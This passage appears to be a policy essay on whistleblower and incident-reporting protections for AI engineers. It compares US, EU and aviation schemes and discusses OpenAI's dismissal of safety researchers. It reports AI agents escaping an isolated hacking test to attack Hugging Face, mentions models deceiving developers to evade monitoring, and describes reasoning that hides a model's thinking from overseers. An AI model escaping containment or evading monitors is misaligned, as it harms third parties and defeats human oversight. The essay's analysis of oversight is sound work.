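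The FRONTIER Act would also override some state law, though less than the draft would. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It does not list retaliation against employees, so SB 53's ban would probably survive. But if courts struck down California's rules on safety frameworks, engineers would have fewer violations to report. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan has been rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are less strict, and may go ahead without Obernolte.

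### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union instead relies on its 2019 whistleblower directive, which Article 87 of the AI Act applies to reports of infringements of the Act. Since August 2026, someone who reports that a company has broken the AI Act has had the same protection as someone who reports an unsafe product. The directive's terms on coverage, belief, motive and participation all apply, and protection is not limited to people in listed safety jobs.

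E would therefore be covered, and so would an outside evaluator who learned of the problem through work. The directive protects only reports of actual or likely breaches, so whether it covers a report of danger depends on what the AI Act forbids. The Act places broad duties on developers of the most capable models, who must assess and reduce systemic risks and keep the models secure. An engineer who reasonably believes that a developer is ignoring a known flaw in its containment can usually describe that as a failure to reduce a risk. The European Union's AI Office has also opened a reporting channel specifically for AI, which people from AIWI helped shape.

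The directive's main weakness is its geographic reach, because it works through the national laws and courts of member states. An engineer employed in Dublin or Paris can use them against an employer there, but most people who train the largest models work in the United States. The AI Office may well act on a report from San Francisco, but getting a Californian employer to reinstate the person who sent it would be much harder.

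### Company policies

A company can voluntarily go further than any of these laws by protecting all staff, covering reports of dangers that no law forbids, and promising that motive doesn't matter.

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy released that month promised staff protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report possible breaches of the policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. These commitments went beyond the law because the policy covered many risks that no statute mentioned. The policy did not make protection depend on why someone reported or what they had worked on. Anthropic has since rewritten it, and a company can usually change such promises more easily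 than a legislature can change a statute.

Outsiders cannot judge a policy they have not seen, and AIWI is campaigning for AI companies to publish theirs. Staff should also read the policy together with the agreements they have signed, because a promise not to retaliate does little to protect someone whose contract requires the company's permission before they speak to a regulator. According to Luskin, whistleblowers complained to the SEC in 2024 that OpenAI's agreements had failed to exempt reports of securities violations and had made employees give up whistleblower awards. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

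The most useful change for a developer covered by SB 53 would be to open its internal reporting channel to E and everyone else outside the statutory definition. The company already has to run the channel for its safety staff, so the extra work would mostly be reading more reports. It would also hear about dangers from the people who train the models, who may notice them first.

### The texts compared

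The table includes the general state laws because they protect many of the engineers whom the AI statutes miss.

| Text | Who is covered | Belief required | Does motive matter? | Does participation exclude? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Reasonable cause; honest belief for the internal channel | No test, but "good faith" is undefined | No |
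| California, Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Reasonable cause to believe a law was broken | No, under *Mize-Kurzman* | No |
| New York, Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Reasonable belief in a violation or danger | No test | No |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Good-faith belief in a violation or danger | No test, but "good faith" is undefined | No |
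| S. 1792 (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | Reasonable belief, or an actual violation | No test | No, but the report must be a "lawful act" |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Employees and contractors | Reasonable belief, according to Sayidali and colleagues | None in the summary | None in the summary, but the report must be lawful |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Nobody; it offers only a reporting channel | None stated | No | No |
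| EU AI Act with the 2019 directive | Anyone who learned of the breach through work | Reasonable grounds | No, according to the preamble | No |
| Anthropic's scaling policy (October 2024) | Staff | A possible breach of the policy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

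## How role and motive return when a dismissal is contested

Neither California's SB 53 nor the pending federal bill, S. 1792, prohibits a company from dismissing an engineer for misconduct or poor work. If the engineer sues, the company will probably cite the engineer's conduct as the reason for the dismissal, so role and motive become issues in the case even though the statute doesn't mention them.

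### The steps of proof

Under the aviation-law burdens of proof that S. 1792 adopts, and the similar ones in SB 53 and California's general whistleblower statute, a case proceeds in this order:

1. The employee shows that they made a report the law protects.
2. They show that someone involved in the dismissal knew or suspected it.
3. They show that the report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the dismissal.
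4. The employer can still win with the same-action defence, by proving with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them without the report.

The reporter's part in the fault matters little at the first three steps, because it doesn't change what the report contained or whether a manager read it, but it may be the employer's whole case at the fourth.

Suppose the company dismisses B ten days after the report, and a judge finds that the report contributed to the decision. The judge also thinks there is a 65% chance that the company would have dismissed B over the incomplete test anyway. The company would win under the ordinary civil standard but lose under the stricter one, which requires a high probability, though it has no official percentage.

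That is hard on the company, which would probably have dismissed B anyway. The justification is that the company holds nearly all the evidence about its own decision, such as drafts, messages between managers and records of what happened to other staff. If that evidence leaves real doubt, the company loses under the stricter standard.

Other laws put the burden of proof on the employee. Several federal appeals courts require someone who claims retaliation under the False Claims Act to prove that they would have kept their job if they had not made the report. With a 65% chance that B would have been fired anyway, B would lose. The same sign-off can therefore defeat B's claim under one statute but not another, although neither contains a clean-hands rule.

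### Whether the employer must have meant to retaliate

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for customers of the bank UBS, and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his manager that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant it. The manager, who had recently given him a strong review, recommended cutting his post or moving him to a job that didn't require certification. UBS dismissed Murray in February 2012, citing financial difficulties.

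In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Murray had to prove that his report contributed to his dismissal, but not that UBS felt any hostility toward him for making it. The decision reversed the Second Circuit, which had thrown out a jury verdict for Murray because the judge had not told jurors that he must prove retaliatory intent. Courts already examine the employer's reasons through the same-action defence, which succeeds if the employer shows that it would also have dismissed an otherwise identical employee who had made no report.

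Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at public companies and uses the aviation law's burdens of proof. A court would probably read S. 1792 the same way. If a manager admires Engineer A for raising the alarm about the containment but dismisses A because customers have become nervous, the manager's goodwill would not be a defence.

The third step remained a real test after the ruling. When the case returned to the Second Circuit, a divided panel threw out the verdict again in 2025. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect" the decision in any way, but the panel held that the report must actually have helped cause the decision.

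### Telling a real reason from a pretext

When a federal agency argues that it would have taken the same action even if the employee had not reported anything, courts weigh three things: how strong the agency's evidence is for its stated reason, whether the people involved had a motive to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who had not made reports. Courts apply much the same test to private employers.

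Timing is usually the easiest evidence to find. A short gap between report and dismissal helps the employee, but the gap between the company's discovery of the misconduct and the dismissal can matter more. If the company had known about B's sign-off for six months and dismissed B a week after the report, something other than the sign-off probably prompted the dismissal. Timing can also favour the employer. The Supreme Court held in *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001) that going ahead with a step the employer was already considering before a complaint is not evidence of retaliation.

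The best evidence is how the company treated an employee who did the same thing under the same rules but reported nothing. A small safety team may have no such employee, so a company should keep records of how it handles breaches across all its teams.

A written rule helps an employer defend a dismissal if the rule existed before the conduct, staff knew about it, and the company enforced it. A ban on unapproved messaging apps is weak support if half the managers use them. The employee can also point to departures from procedure, such as a skipped warning, no chance to reply, or an explanation that keeps changing. A sudden dismissal is weaker evidence on its own, because most American employers can lawfully dismiss people without notice or written reasons, and an employer that suspects a leak may not want to reveal what it knows.

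An employee who proves that the employer's stated reason was false can still lose. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), an age-discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that jurors may infer an unlawful reason from a false one but don't have to. A manager might have lied to hide favouritism, for example.

### OpenAI's account of the October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang co-led the preparation of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

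The background is a dispute about whether people can monitor AI models' thinking. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives overseers a chance to notice bad intentions. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of this reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes how security staff called in the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings.

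OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. On 9 October its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a significant breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described. They denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. In the same statement, which the Indian Express reproduces, they added that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, had "championed their voices", and would remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes.

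An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI also alleged a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

### The researchers' account

All three deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They describe being given different reasons for their dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni says he heard that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang wrote that the only reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email.

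Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes Wang as saying that OpenAI gave her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She said the inbox was merged with her own on her phone, so she opened a sensitive message by mistake, and that she told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what it objected to in Wang's conduct.

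On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they had followed "the working norms of the time", and that colleagues could no longer tell where the line was. They denied being the source of The Information's story. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, according to the letter, they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. The researchers urged OpenAI to keep its commitment to outside auditors, keep its models open to monitoring, and let its researchers talk freely with the rest of the field. OpenAI replied that it agreed about monitoring and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

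Balesni and Korbak had both been raising concerns about monitoring. Balesni says he discussed a proposal to avoid unmonitorable designs with a board member and a senior executive, and had permission to speak to Greenblatt about it. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. Korbak believes he lost his job because of his warnings about monitoring, and Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual". He later said that part of him wished the cause had been a badly run investigation combined with paranoia and lack of sleep.

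If OpenAI sincerely but wrongly concluded that the three had leaked secrets, and their warnings played no part, the dismissals would be unfair but would not legally count as retaliation. Even if OpenAI correctly found that someone had broken a rule, that finding would not be enough to defend the dismissal if the company normally overlooked such breaches.

### What happened afterwards

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October about the three people it had dismissed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, why it justified dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November and a promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information.

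On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says it cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The agreements are some evidence against the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but they don't explain why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

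### Which facts would decide a claim

OpenAI has not made public what information it believes the three mishandled, which policies they broke, who made the decision, or what it did about the other employees it interviewed. Without those facts, an outsider cannot tell which account is right. The table shows what each part of a claim would depend on.

| Legal test | Would help the researchers | Would help OpenAI |
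|---|---|---|
| Protected report | A warning to a manager about a danger or violation that the statute covers | A disagreement about research, or a warning given only to outsiders |
| Knowledge | The people who decided had seen the warnings | They knew only the results of the leak investigation |
| Contributing factor | Messages citing safety advocacy as a reason to investigate or dismiss | Investigators chose people by their access to the leaked design |
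| Same-action defence | Others who used disappearing messages kept their jobs | OpenAI had dismissed people for the same breach who had raised no concerns |
| But-for causation, where a law requires it | Proof that they would still be employed if they had stayed silent | A separate reason that would probably have led to dismissal anyway |

Knowledge may be the easiest element for Balesni to prove. He posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal in an OpenAI channel whose members included the chief scientist. OpenAI's leaders also acknowledged that they knew about at least some of the criticism when they praised the three for speaking up. After *Murray*, that praise would not defeat a claim under a contributing-factor statute, though it is some evidence that the company tolerated dissent.

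The first element could be harder to prove because METR, although OpenAI invited it in, is not among the recipients listed in SB 53 or California's general law. If OpenAI proved that it dismissed Korbak only for what he told METR, it might defeat a claim under those statutes without showing that he had leaked anything. His internal warnings about monitoring could still qualify, but he would have to show that they were connected to his dismissal.

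If OpenAI cited its April 2024 dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner to show that it treats leaks consistently, he would be a poor comparator, because he had also raised concerns about security. He says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders. *openai 8 the right to warn* repeats his claim that OpenAI told him his security memo was the reason he was dismissed rather than warned. If that is accurate, the memo was a contributing factor in his dismissal, because it raised the penalty for the leak from a warning to dismissal.

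An employer can also give a reason for dismissal that has nothing to do with information. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy team and had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. According to the Wall Street Journal, the company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation false, and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised. If such a case went to court, how the employer had treated other people accused of similar conduct would matter much more than whether adult mode was a good idea.

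### When reporting is the job

Korbak's statement that talking to METR was his job is a good answer to an accusation that he went behind the company's back. But it also makes those conversations part of his duties, and an employer may argue that duty speech is not whistleblowing.

The best-known limit on protection for duty speech comes from *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), a case about a prosecutor's memo on inaccuracies in a police affidavit. The Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. That decision doesn't bind private companies or control what a whistleblower statute covers, but courts have sometimes applied similar limits when interpreting statutes.

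Federal whistleblower law still makes some duty speech harder to protect. Government employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must prove that the agency acted "in reprisal for" a disclosure they made in the normal course of that work. Employees in other posts have a lighter burden, because they only have to prove that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the agency's action.

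Nuclear law took a better approach. In *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* (1984), the Ninth Circuit held that the law protected a quality-control inspector who raised safety problems internally, reasoning that a contractor may not dismiss inspectors for doing their jobs too well. California's general whistleblower law also covers reports that employees make as part of their jobs, and SB 53 must cover many of these reports, since the people it protects are safety staff.

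A court can give timing little weight when an employee reports failures routinely. If a tester files four failure reports a week, any dismissal will come within days of a report, so employers can reasonably worry that a court relying on timing would always suspect retaliation. The court can instead look for a report that stood out, perhaps because it delayed a launch or because a manager asked the tester to withdraw it. It does not need to exclude the other reports from protection.

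In March 2026 Senator Grassley introduced a bill on duty speech, meaning reports that employees make as part of their jobs. S. 1792 itself should state that these reports count, under the same burden of proof as any other report. It should also protect reports to outside evaluators that the company has engaged. OpenAI's new assessors will interview researchers and engineers, so more of its employees will soon be in the position Korbak describes.

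Companies can prevent some of these disputes by writing down what staff may tell evaluators. When Anthropic gave METR's staff "employee-like access" in the autumn of 2026, it told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures. An engineer may dislike that exception but can find out about it before talking to an evaluator.

### Engineer B's case

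Suppose B reports the hole to a regulator and to the manager who ordered the sign-off, and the company dismisses B two weeks later, citing the sign-off.

If the statute protects the report, the manager knew about it, and the timing suggests that it contributed to the dismissal, the company's defence depends on how it treated others involved in signing off incomplete tests. If it dismissed three other engineers for signing them, none of whom had reported anything, B will probably lose. If it only warned those engineers, or if it kept the manager who gave the instruction, the defence is weak. The manager isn't a perfect comparator, since managing and testing are different jobs, but it is hard for the company to argue that the sign-off was intolerable if it tolerated the order to make it.

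B has another problem if the company learned of the sign-off from the report. The report then literally helped to cause the dismissal, because it revealed the misconduct, but courts have not always accepted that as enough. Michael Koziara, a railway foreman, reported an injury, and during the investigation that followed, a colleague mentioned that Koziara had taken railway ties home. The company dismissed him for theft. In 2016 the Seventh Circuit overturned a jury verdict in his favour, reasoning that the injury report had merely led the company to discover separate misconduct.

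That reasoning is harsher for B than for Koziara, whose theft had nothing to do with his injury, because B cannot explain the hole in the containment without explaining the test that missed it. A drafter could bar an employer from relying on a reporter's account of their own part in the danger unless it has dismissed others for the same conduct. That clause would give C little protection if the company had dismissed other people for falsifying results. If the company learned of the sign-off only after dismissing B, it could use the sign-off only to limit B's remedy.

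### Engineer D's case

Suppose D reports the hole three days after the bad review, and the company dismisses D a month later, citing poor performance.

The review came before the report, which helps the company. If a manager had already written to the personnel department about dismissing D, the company can rely on *Breeden*. If the review recommended only training, the company must explain what changed in the month after the report. If the review was a response to an earlier warning, that warning might be protected too.

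Suppose the company gave ten other engineers the same rating over the past two years, and none of them reported anything. The company has a strong defence if it dismissed nine of them within two months of the rating, and almost none if it dismissed only one. If it dismissed six, it might prove that it would more likely than not have dismissed D without the report, but it would struggle to meet the clear-and-convincing standard without better evidence about D's work.

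The competitor's offer gives the company a different argument, that it feared D would take its secrets to the competitor. The court would want to know how the company treats other engineers with rival offers. If it normally cuts off their access to sensitive systems, or offers them more money to stay, it would need another explanation for dismissing D.

The company cannot use D's resentment in the same way. If it argues that it dismissed D for making the report out of spite, it admits that the report was a reason for the dismissal. It would have to show that D did something else wrong, such as threatening a colleague, and that the same act would have led it to dismiss an engineer who held no grudge.

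## Incident reporting for engineers who made or missed the fault

Engineer B cannot explain the hole in the containment without admitting to the incomplete test, and a whistleblower rule helps B only after the company has retaliated. Under non-punitive reporting, the organisation promises in advance not to punish honest errors that people disclose. The promise does not cover deliberate or reckless acts.

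An incident report describes an event and its circumstances, such as an AI agent connecting to an outside network address at two in the morning. The person filing it doesn't have to claim that anyone broke a law or behaved badly. Often the person whose error caused the event files the report, because nobody else may have noticed it. A report can also cover a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't.

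The same facts can go into either kind of report. B could tell a regulator that a manager ordered a false sign-off to meet a launch date. Or B could write that the test left out encoded requests, that the filter lets them through, and that the launch checklist marks the test complete. The second version is enough to get the filter fixed, and it is easier to write for someone who likes the manager or isn't sure the manager did anything wrong.

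Incident reporting works only if the recipient wants to fix the problem. If the company already knows about the fault and has decided to ignore it, another incident report won't help, and the engineer needs the protection of a whistleblower law. Engineers should never lose that protection because they filed an incident report first.

### How American aviation separates the report from the penalty

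In December 1974 an airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped, but no system existed to warn every airline. In the presentation *Learning from Incidents*, Christensen (2007), a director of the Danish aviation regulator, says the crash led to the first American reporting system.

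The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the programme in April 1975. The FAA also penalises pilots, so that August it arranged for the space agency, NASA, to receive the reports instead. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else fills in a form with a detachable strip that identifies them.
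2. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the responsible agencies with the name attached.
3. For any other report, NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. It then stamps the strip with the date and returns it, keeping no copy.
4. NASA deletes everything else that could identify the reporter or the people mentioned.
5. It sends urgent warnings to the FAA and others without names, and publishes periodic findings.

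According to the ASRS, NASA's incident reporting system, its staff are retired controllers, retired mechanics, and active or retired pilots. Its analysts and managers are not allowed to hold a continuing job with the FAA or an airline.

The reporter gets two separate protections. The FAA will not ask NASA for the reports or use them in enforcement, except those about crimes and accidents. The second protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation some other way, for example from a control tower. It may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if:

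- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person proves that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and taxis onto a runway without permission, and the tower tells the FAA. A pilot who posted an incident report to NASA on the fourth day has a date-stamped strip from the form as proof and keeps the licence. One who realised the mistake at once but waited until the twelfth day has no such assurance, because the report is due within ten days of noticing the mistake.

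The two protections differ for someone like Engineer C. A mechanic who deliberately skips an inspection can't have the penalty waived. But if the act was not a crime and caused no accident, the FAA still can't use the mechanic's report as evidence. It has to find the violation some other way, such as through the maintenance records.

These promises bind the FAA, not the airline, which could still discipline the pilot. An AI engineer usually has more to fear from an employer than from a regulator, so copying the American scheme unchanged would leave engineers unprotected from their employers.

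### How the European rule reaches the employer

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires many aviation workers to report safety events, including pilots, controllers, and people who design, manufacture or maintain aircraft or sign them off as fit to fly. They must report a listed event within 72 hours of learning of it if it may pose a significant risk to safety. Their organisation then has another 72 hours to tell the authority. People can use a voluntary channel to report anything else they consider a hazard.

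In aviation incident reporting, an event counts if it could endanger someone unless corrected, even if it has caused no harm yet. A design engineer who finds a cracked part on a parked aircraft may therefore have to report it. Most AI laws, by contrast, deal with harm that has already occurred.

In return, the employer may not treat the reporter, or anyone else the report mentions, worse because of what it contains. Authorities may not use the report against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. Subject to national criminal law, member states also may not prosecute unpremeditated or inadvertent breaches that they learn of only through a report. People harmed by the error can still sue.

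The regulation has two exceptions. The first is wilful misconduct. The second has several parts, all of which must be present:

- a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk;
- a profound failure to take the care that the job evidently requires;
- as a result, foreseeable damage to people or property, or a serious reduction in safety.

An ordinary careless mistake doesn't meet that test. Engineer B's sign-off might, if B knew that the untested part was the one most likely to fail. C's falsification is wilful misconduct, so C would lose protection altogether. The European Union also lets member states give more protection, including by dropping these exceptions in some proceedings.

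Under one provision in the preamble, a person mentioned in a report should lose protection if they had their own duty to report the event and intentionally didn't. This is particularly useful for teams. If a technician and a supervisor both know about a faulty repair, the supervisor can't safely stay quiet once the technician reports it. Each therefore has a reason to report promptly, a little like cartel members racing to confess, but neither has to accuse the other.

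### What happened to reporting in Denmark

Reporting can fall when reports stop being confidential, as it did in Denmark. In 1997, according to Christensen, freedom-of-information law forced the Danish regulator to reveal the contents of reports. By 1998 it was receiving half as many as in 1996. In 2001 parliament unanimously changed the law to make reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive.

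Under the Danish system described in SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), a person who reported within 72 hours was immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Breaching confidentiality and failing to report both became offences. If a pilot reported a controller's error, the controller stayed protected by reporting the same event.

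Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, records that reports about flight operations rose by more than 75% over the system's first two years. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About a quarter came from air traffic control and included many events that nobody had previously reported. The increase lasted, and reports averaged about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

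It is impossible to tell how much of this increase came from removing punishment, because Parliament introduced immunity and confidentiality at the same time as a duty to report, with a fine for failing to report. The comparison may also start from an unusually low point. If reports were still at half their 1996 level just before the reform, a 75% rise would bring them to only 87.5% of that level. Some of the increase may therefore have been a recovery of trust lost through the disclosures of 1997.

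More reports don't necessarily mean safer flying. There were 23 reports of Danish private pilots entering runways without permission in 2002, 52 in 2003 and 9 in 2006. Most likely, people first reported more of these events, and then pilots had fewer of them because the regulator used the reports to run a safety campaign. But the figures count reports, so they can't separate a change in behaviour from a change in willingness to report.

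EU-wide results have the same limitation. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) found that the number of reports per year in the central database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, more than growth in air traffic would explain. It concluded that the regulation had probably helped to reduce accidents, but that nobody could say by how much.

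The evaluation also found that a good rule can have little effect in practice. Member states had to appoint a body to enforce the protections, yet only 4 of 31 industry participants at a workshop knew of one in their country. At another point, 23 of 25 said it was unclear what happened to reports after submission. Authorities spent so much time processing reports that they had little left for analysing them. An AI scheme could easily overload authorities in the same way, because a busy evaluation team can produce thousands of odd events a week.

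### Whether such schemes shelter the careless

A passenger might reasonably ask why a pilot who nearly caused a collision should escape a penalty by filling in a form. People may also check their work less carefully if they know a report will excuse them.

GAIN Working Group E, a group of airline, union and regulatory representatives, drew on American legal writing to set out both sides of whether punishing negligence makes people more careful. One view is that the threat of punishment gives people an additional reason to take care. The other is that a negligent person did not notice the risk, so the threat could not have deterred them. But people can choose how hard to look for risks, and the threat could influence that choice.

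Without a reporting scheme, a company can punish very few near misses because it discovers so few of them. Suppose engineers make 100 harmless errors in a network filter each year and the company would discover five of them itself. Punishing those five gives engineers a reason to hide the other 95. Waiving penalties for engineers who report their errors means giving up five punishments, but it may reveal dozens of holes in the filter. A waiver is much less worthwhile for events that would have come to light anyway, which is a good reason for the American and Danish schemes to exclude accidents.

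The working group also rejected a blanket amnesty, because employees would not find it credible if it covered sabotage. It distinguished errors and ordinary negligence, where the person was unaware of the risk, from recklessness, where they knowingly took an unjustified risk. It opposed judging people by results. Two engineers who each delete the wrong line from a filter have made the same mistake, even if an agent happens to escape through only one of the gaps.

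The group presents a substitution test to help decide whether someone is to blame. The test is one stage of a decision tree by the psychologist James Reason. Colleagues ask whether another motivated and equally competent person could have made the same error in the same circumstances. If so, the person who made it is probably blameless. For B, colleagues would ask whether other engineers would have signed under the same manager and deadline. If most would have, disciplining B will not make the next sign-off more reliable.

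An employer can take a careless person off a job without punishing them. In Denmark, according to SKYbrary, an employer could retrain an air traffic controller or restrict their duties for safety reasons, but not as a punishment. Investigators could give management the reporter's name if there was a competence problem. This exception reduces confidentiality, but without it nobody could act when one person filed six reports of the same mistake.

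### What AI laws require, and of whom

AI laws have adopted aviation's reporting deadlines but not its protections for people who report. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and New York's RAISE Act will too from January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the deadlines in these laws with those in the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026.

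The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice gives more precise time limits. The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, but the main duties for those systems do not start until December 2027.

| Law or proposal | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline |
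|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | The developer, to the AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
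| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, to a national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers, to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Same as California |

Every duty in the table falls on a company. Unlike the aviation regulation, these rules don't require the engineer who notices an event to report it, and they don't stop the company from disciplining the engineer whose error the report describes. The whistleblower clauses in some of these laws protect a person who makes a report, but they don't excuse that person's mistake.

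The gap affects the company's deadline too. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but the statute does not define "discover", according to a compliance guide published by Mondaq. Suppose an engineer sees an agent escape on 1 March but, fearing blame, tells nobody until 10 March, when a manager hears of it. The report is due on 16 March if the company discovered the incident when the engineer did, or on 25 March if it discovered the incident when the manager heard. To be sure of meeting the earlier date, a company needs engineers who feel safe enough to report their own mistakes the same day.

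California divides the work a little like NASA and the FAA do, with an emergency agency receiving the reports and the Attorney General enforcing the law. But SB 53 contains no promise that enforcers won't use the reports. The federal draft would connect reporting and enforcement more closely. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, state attorneys general could choose to receive all the non-public information that developers submit, and would share responsibility for enforcement.

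Sharing incident reports with enforcers can help hold a company to account, but engineers will be more guarded in explaining an error if a prosecutor may see what they say. A law can address both concerns by requiring the company to report the technical cause but leave out the names and personal statements of staff.

An engineer could instead report through the confidential channel that the FRONTIER Act would open to the public. But if the company identified the engineer from its own logs, the bill would not prevent it from dismissing them for the original mistake.

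### Proposals for near misses and outside researchers

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would widen what people report. One, *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, was published in 2025 by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. It lists 29 kinds of information that a report could contain, seven of them mandatory, so that authorities in different countries can compare cases. The OECD's definitions distinguish an incident, in which harm occurs, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. A hole in a filter that nobody has exploited is a hazard. The framework doesn't protect the people who submit reports.

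Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries. They separate the decisions about who receives reports, whether reporters are anonymous and whether to include near misses. A government could therefore require engineers to report serious harm to a regulator and let them report near misses to a body that has no power to punish, as American aviation does.

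The Great American AI Act draft would allow somewhat earlier warning than the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident, unlike theirs, does not require actual harm. But the draft omits a kind of incident that the state laws include, in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. An engineer who caught a model doing this before it escaped might have no incident to report under the draft.

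*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) is about people outside an AI company who find flaws in its models. It proposes a standard flaw report and a centre that sends each report to every affected developer, since a trick that defeats one model often works on others. It also calls on developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test a system within published rules.

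This safe harbour covers looking for a flaw but not creating one, so it would not help B. Published testing rules could help Engineer A, however. The operators at the Crystal River nuclear plant lost their protection after running an unauthorised test to prove that a danger was real. If a company gives staff an approved way to demonstrate a flaw, such as using a dummy address while a second engineer watches, A can prove the flaw exists without letting an agent reach a real system.

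### The Hugging Face incident

After escaping from an isolated test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation*, published that August, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

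The following hypothetical table shows who might have been able to report something at each stage. It does not imply that anyone at OpenAI noticed a problem and kept quiet.

| When | Who | What they could have reported | Why they might hesitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 11 July | An engineer who built the isolation | A connection between machines, or to the internet, that should have been closed | The fault is in their own work, and nothing has happened |
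| 11–13 July | Someone monitoring the test | Agents sending messages that the test should have prevented | They may have missed the first ones, or think this is part of the test |
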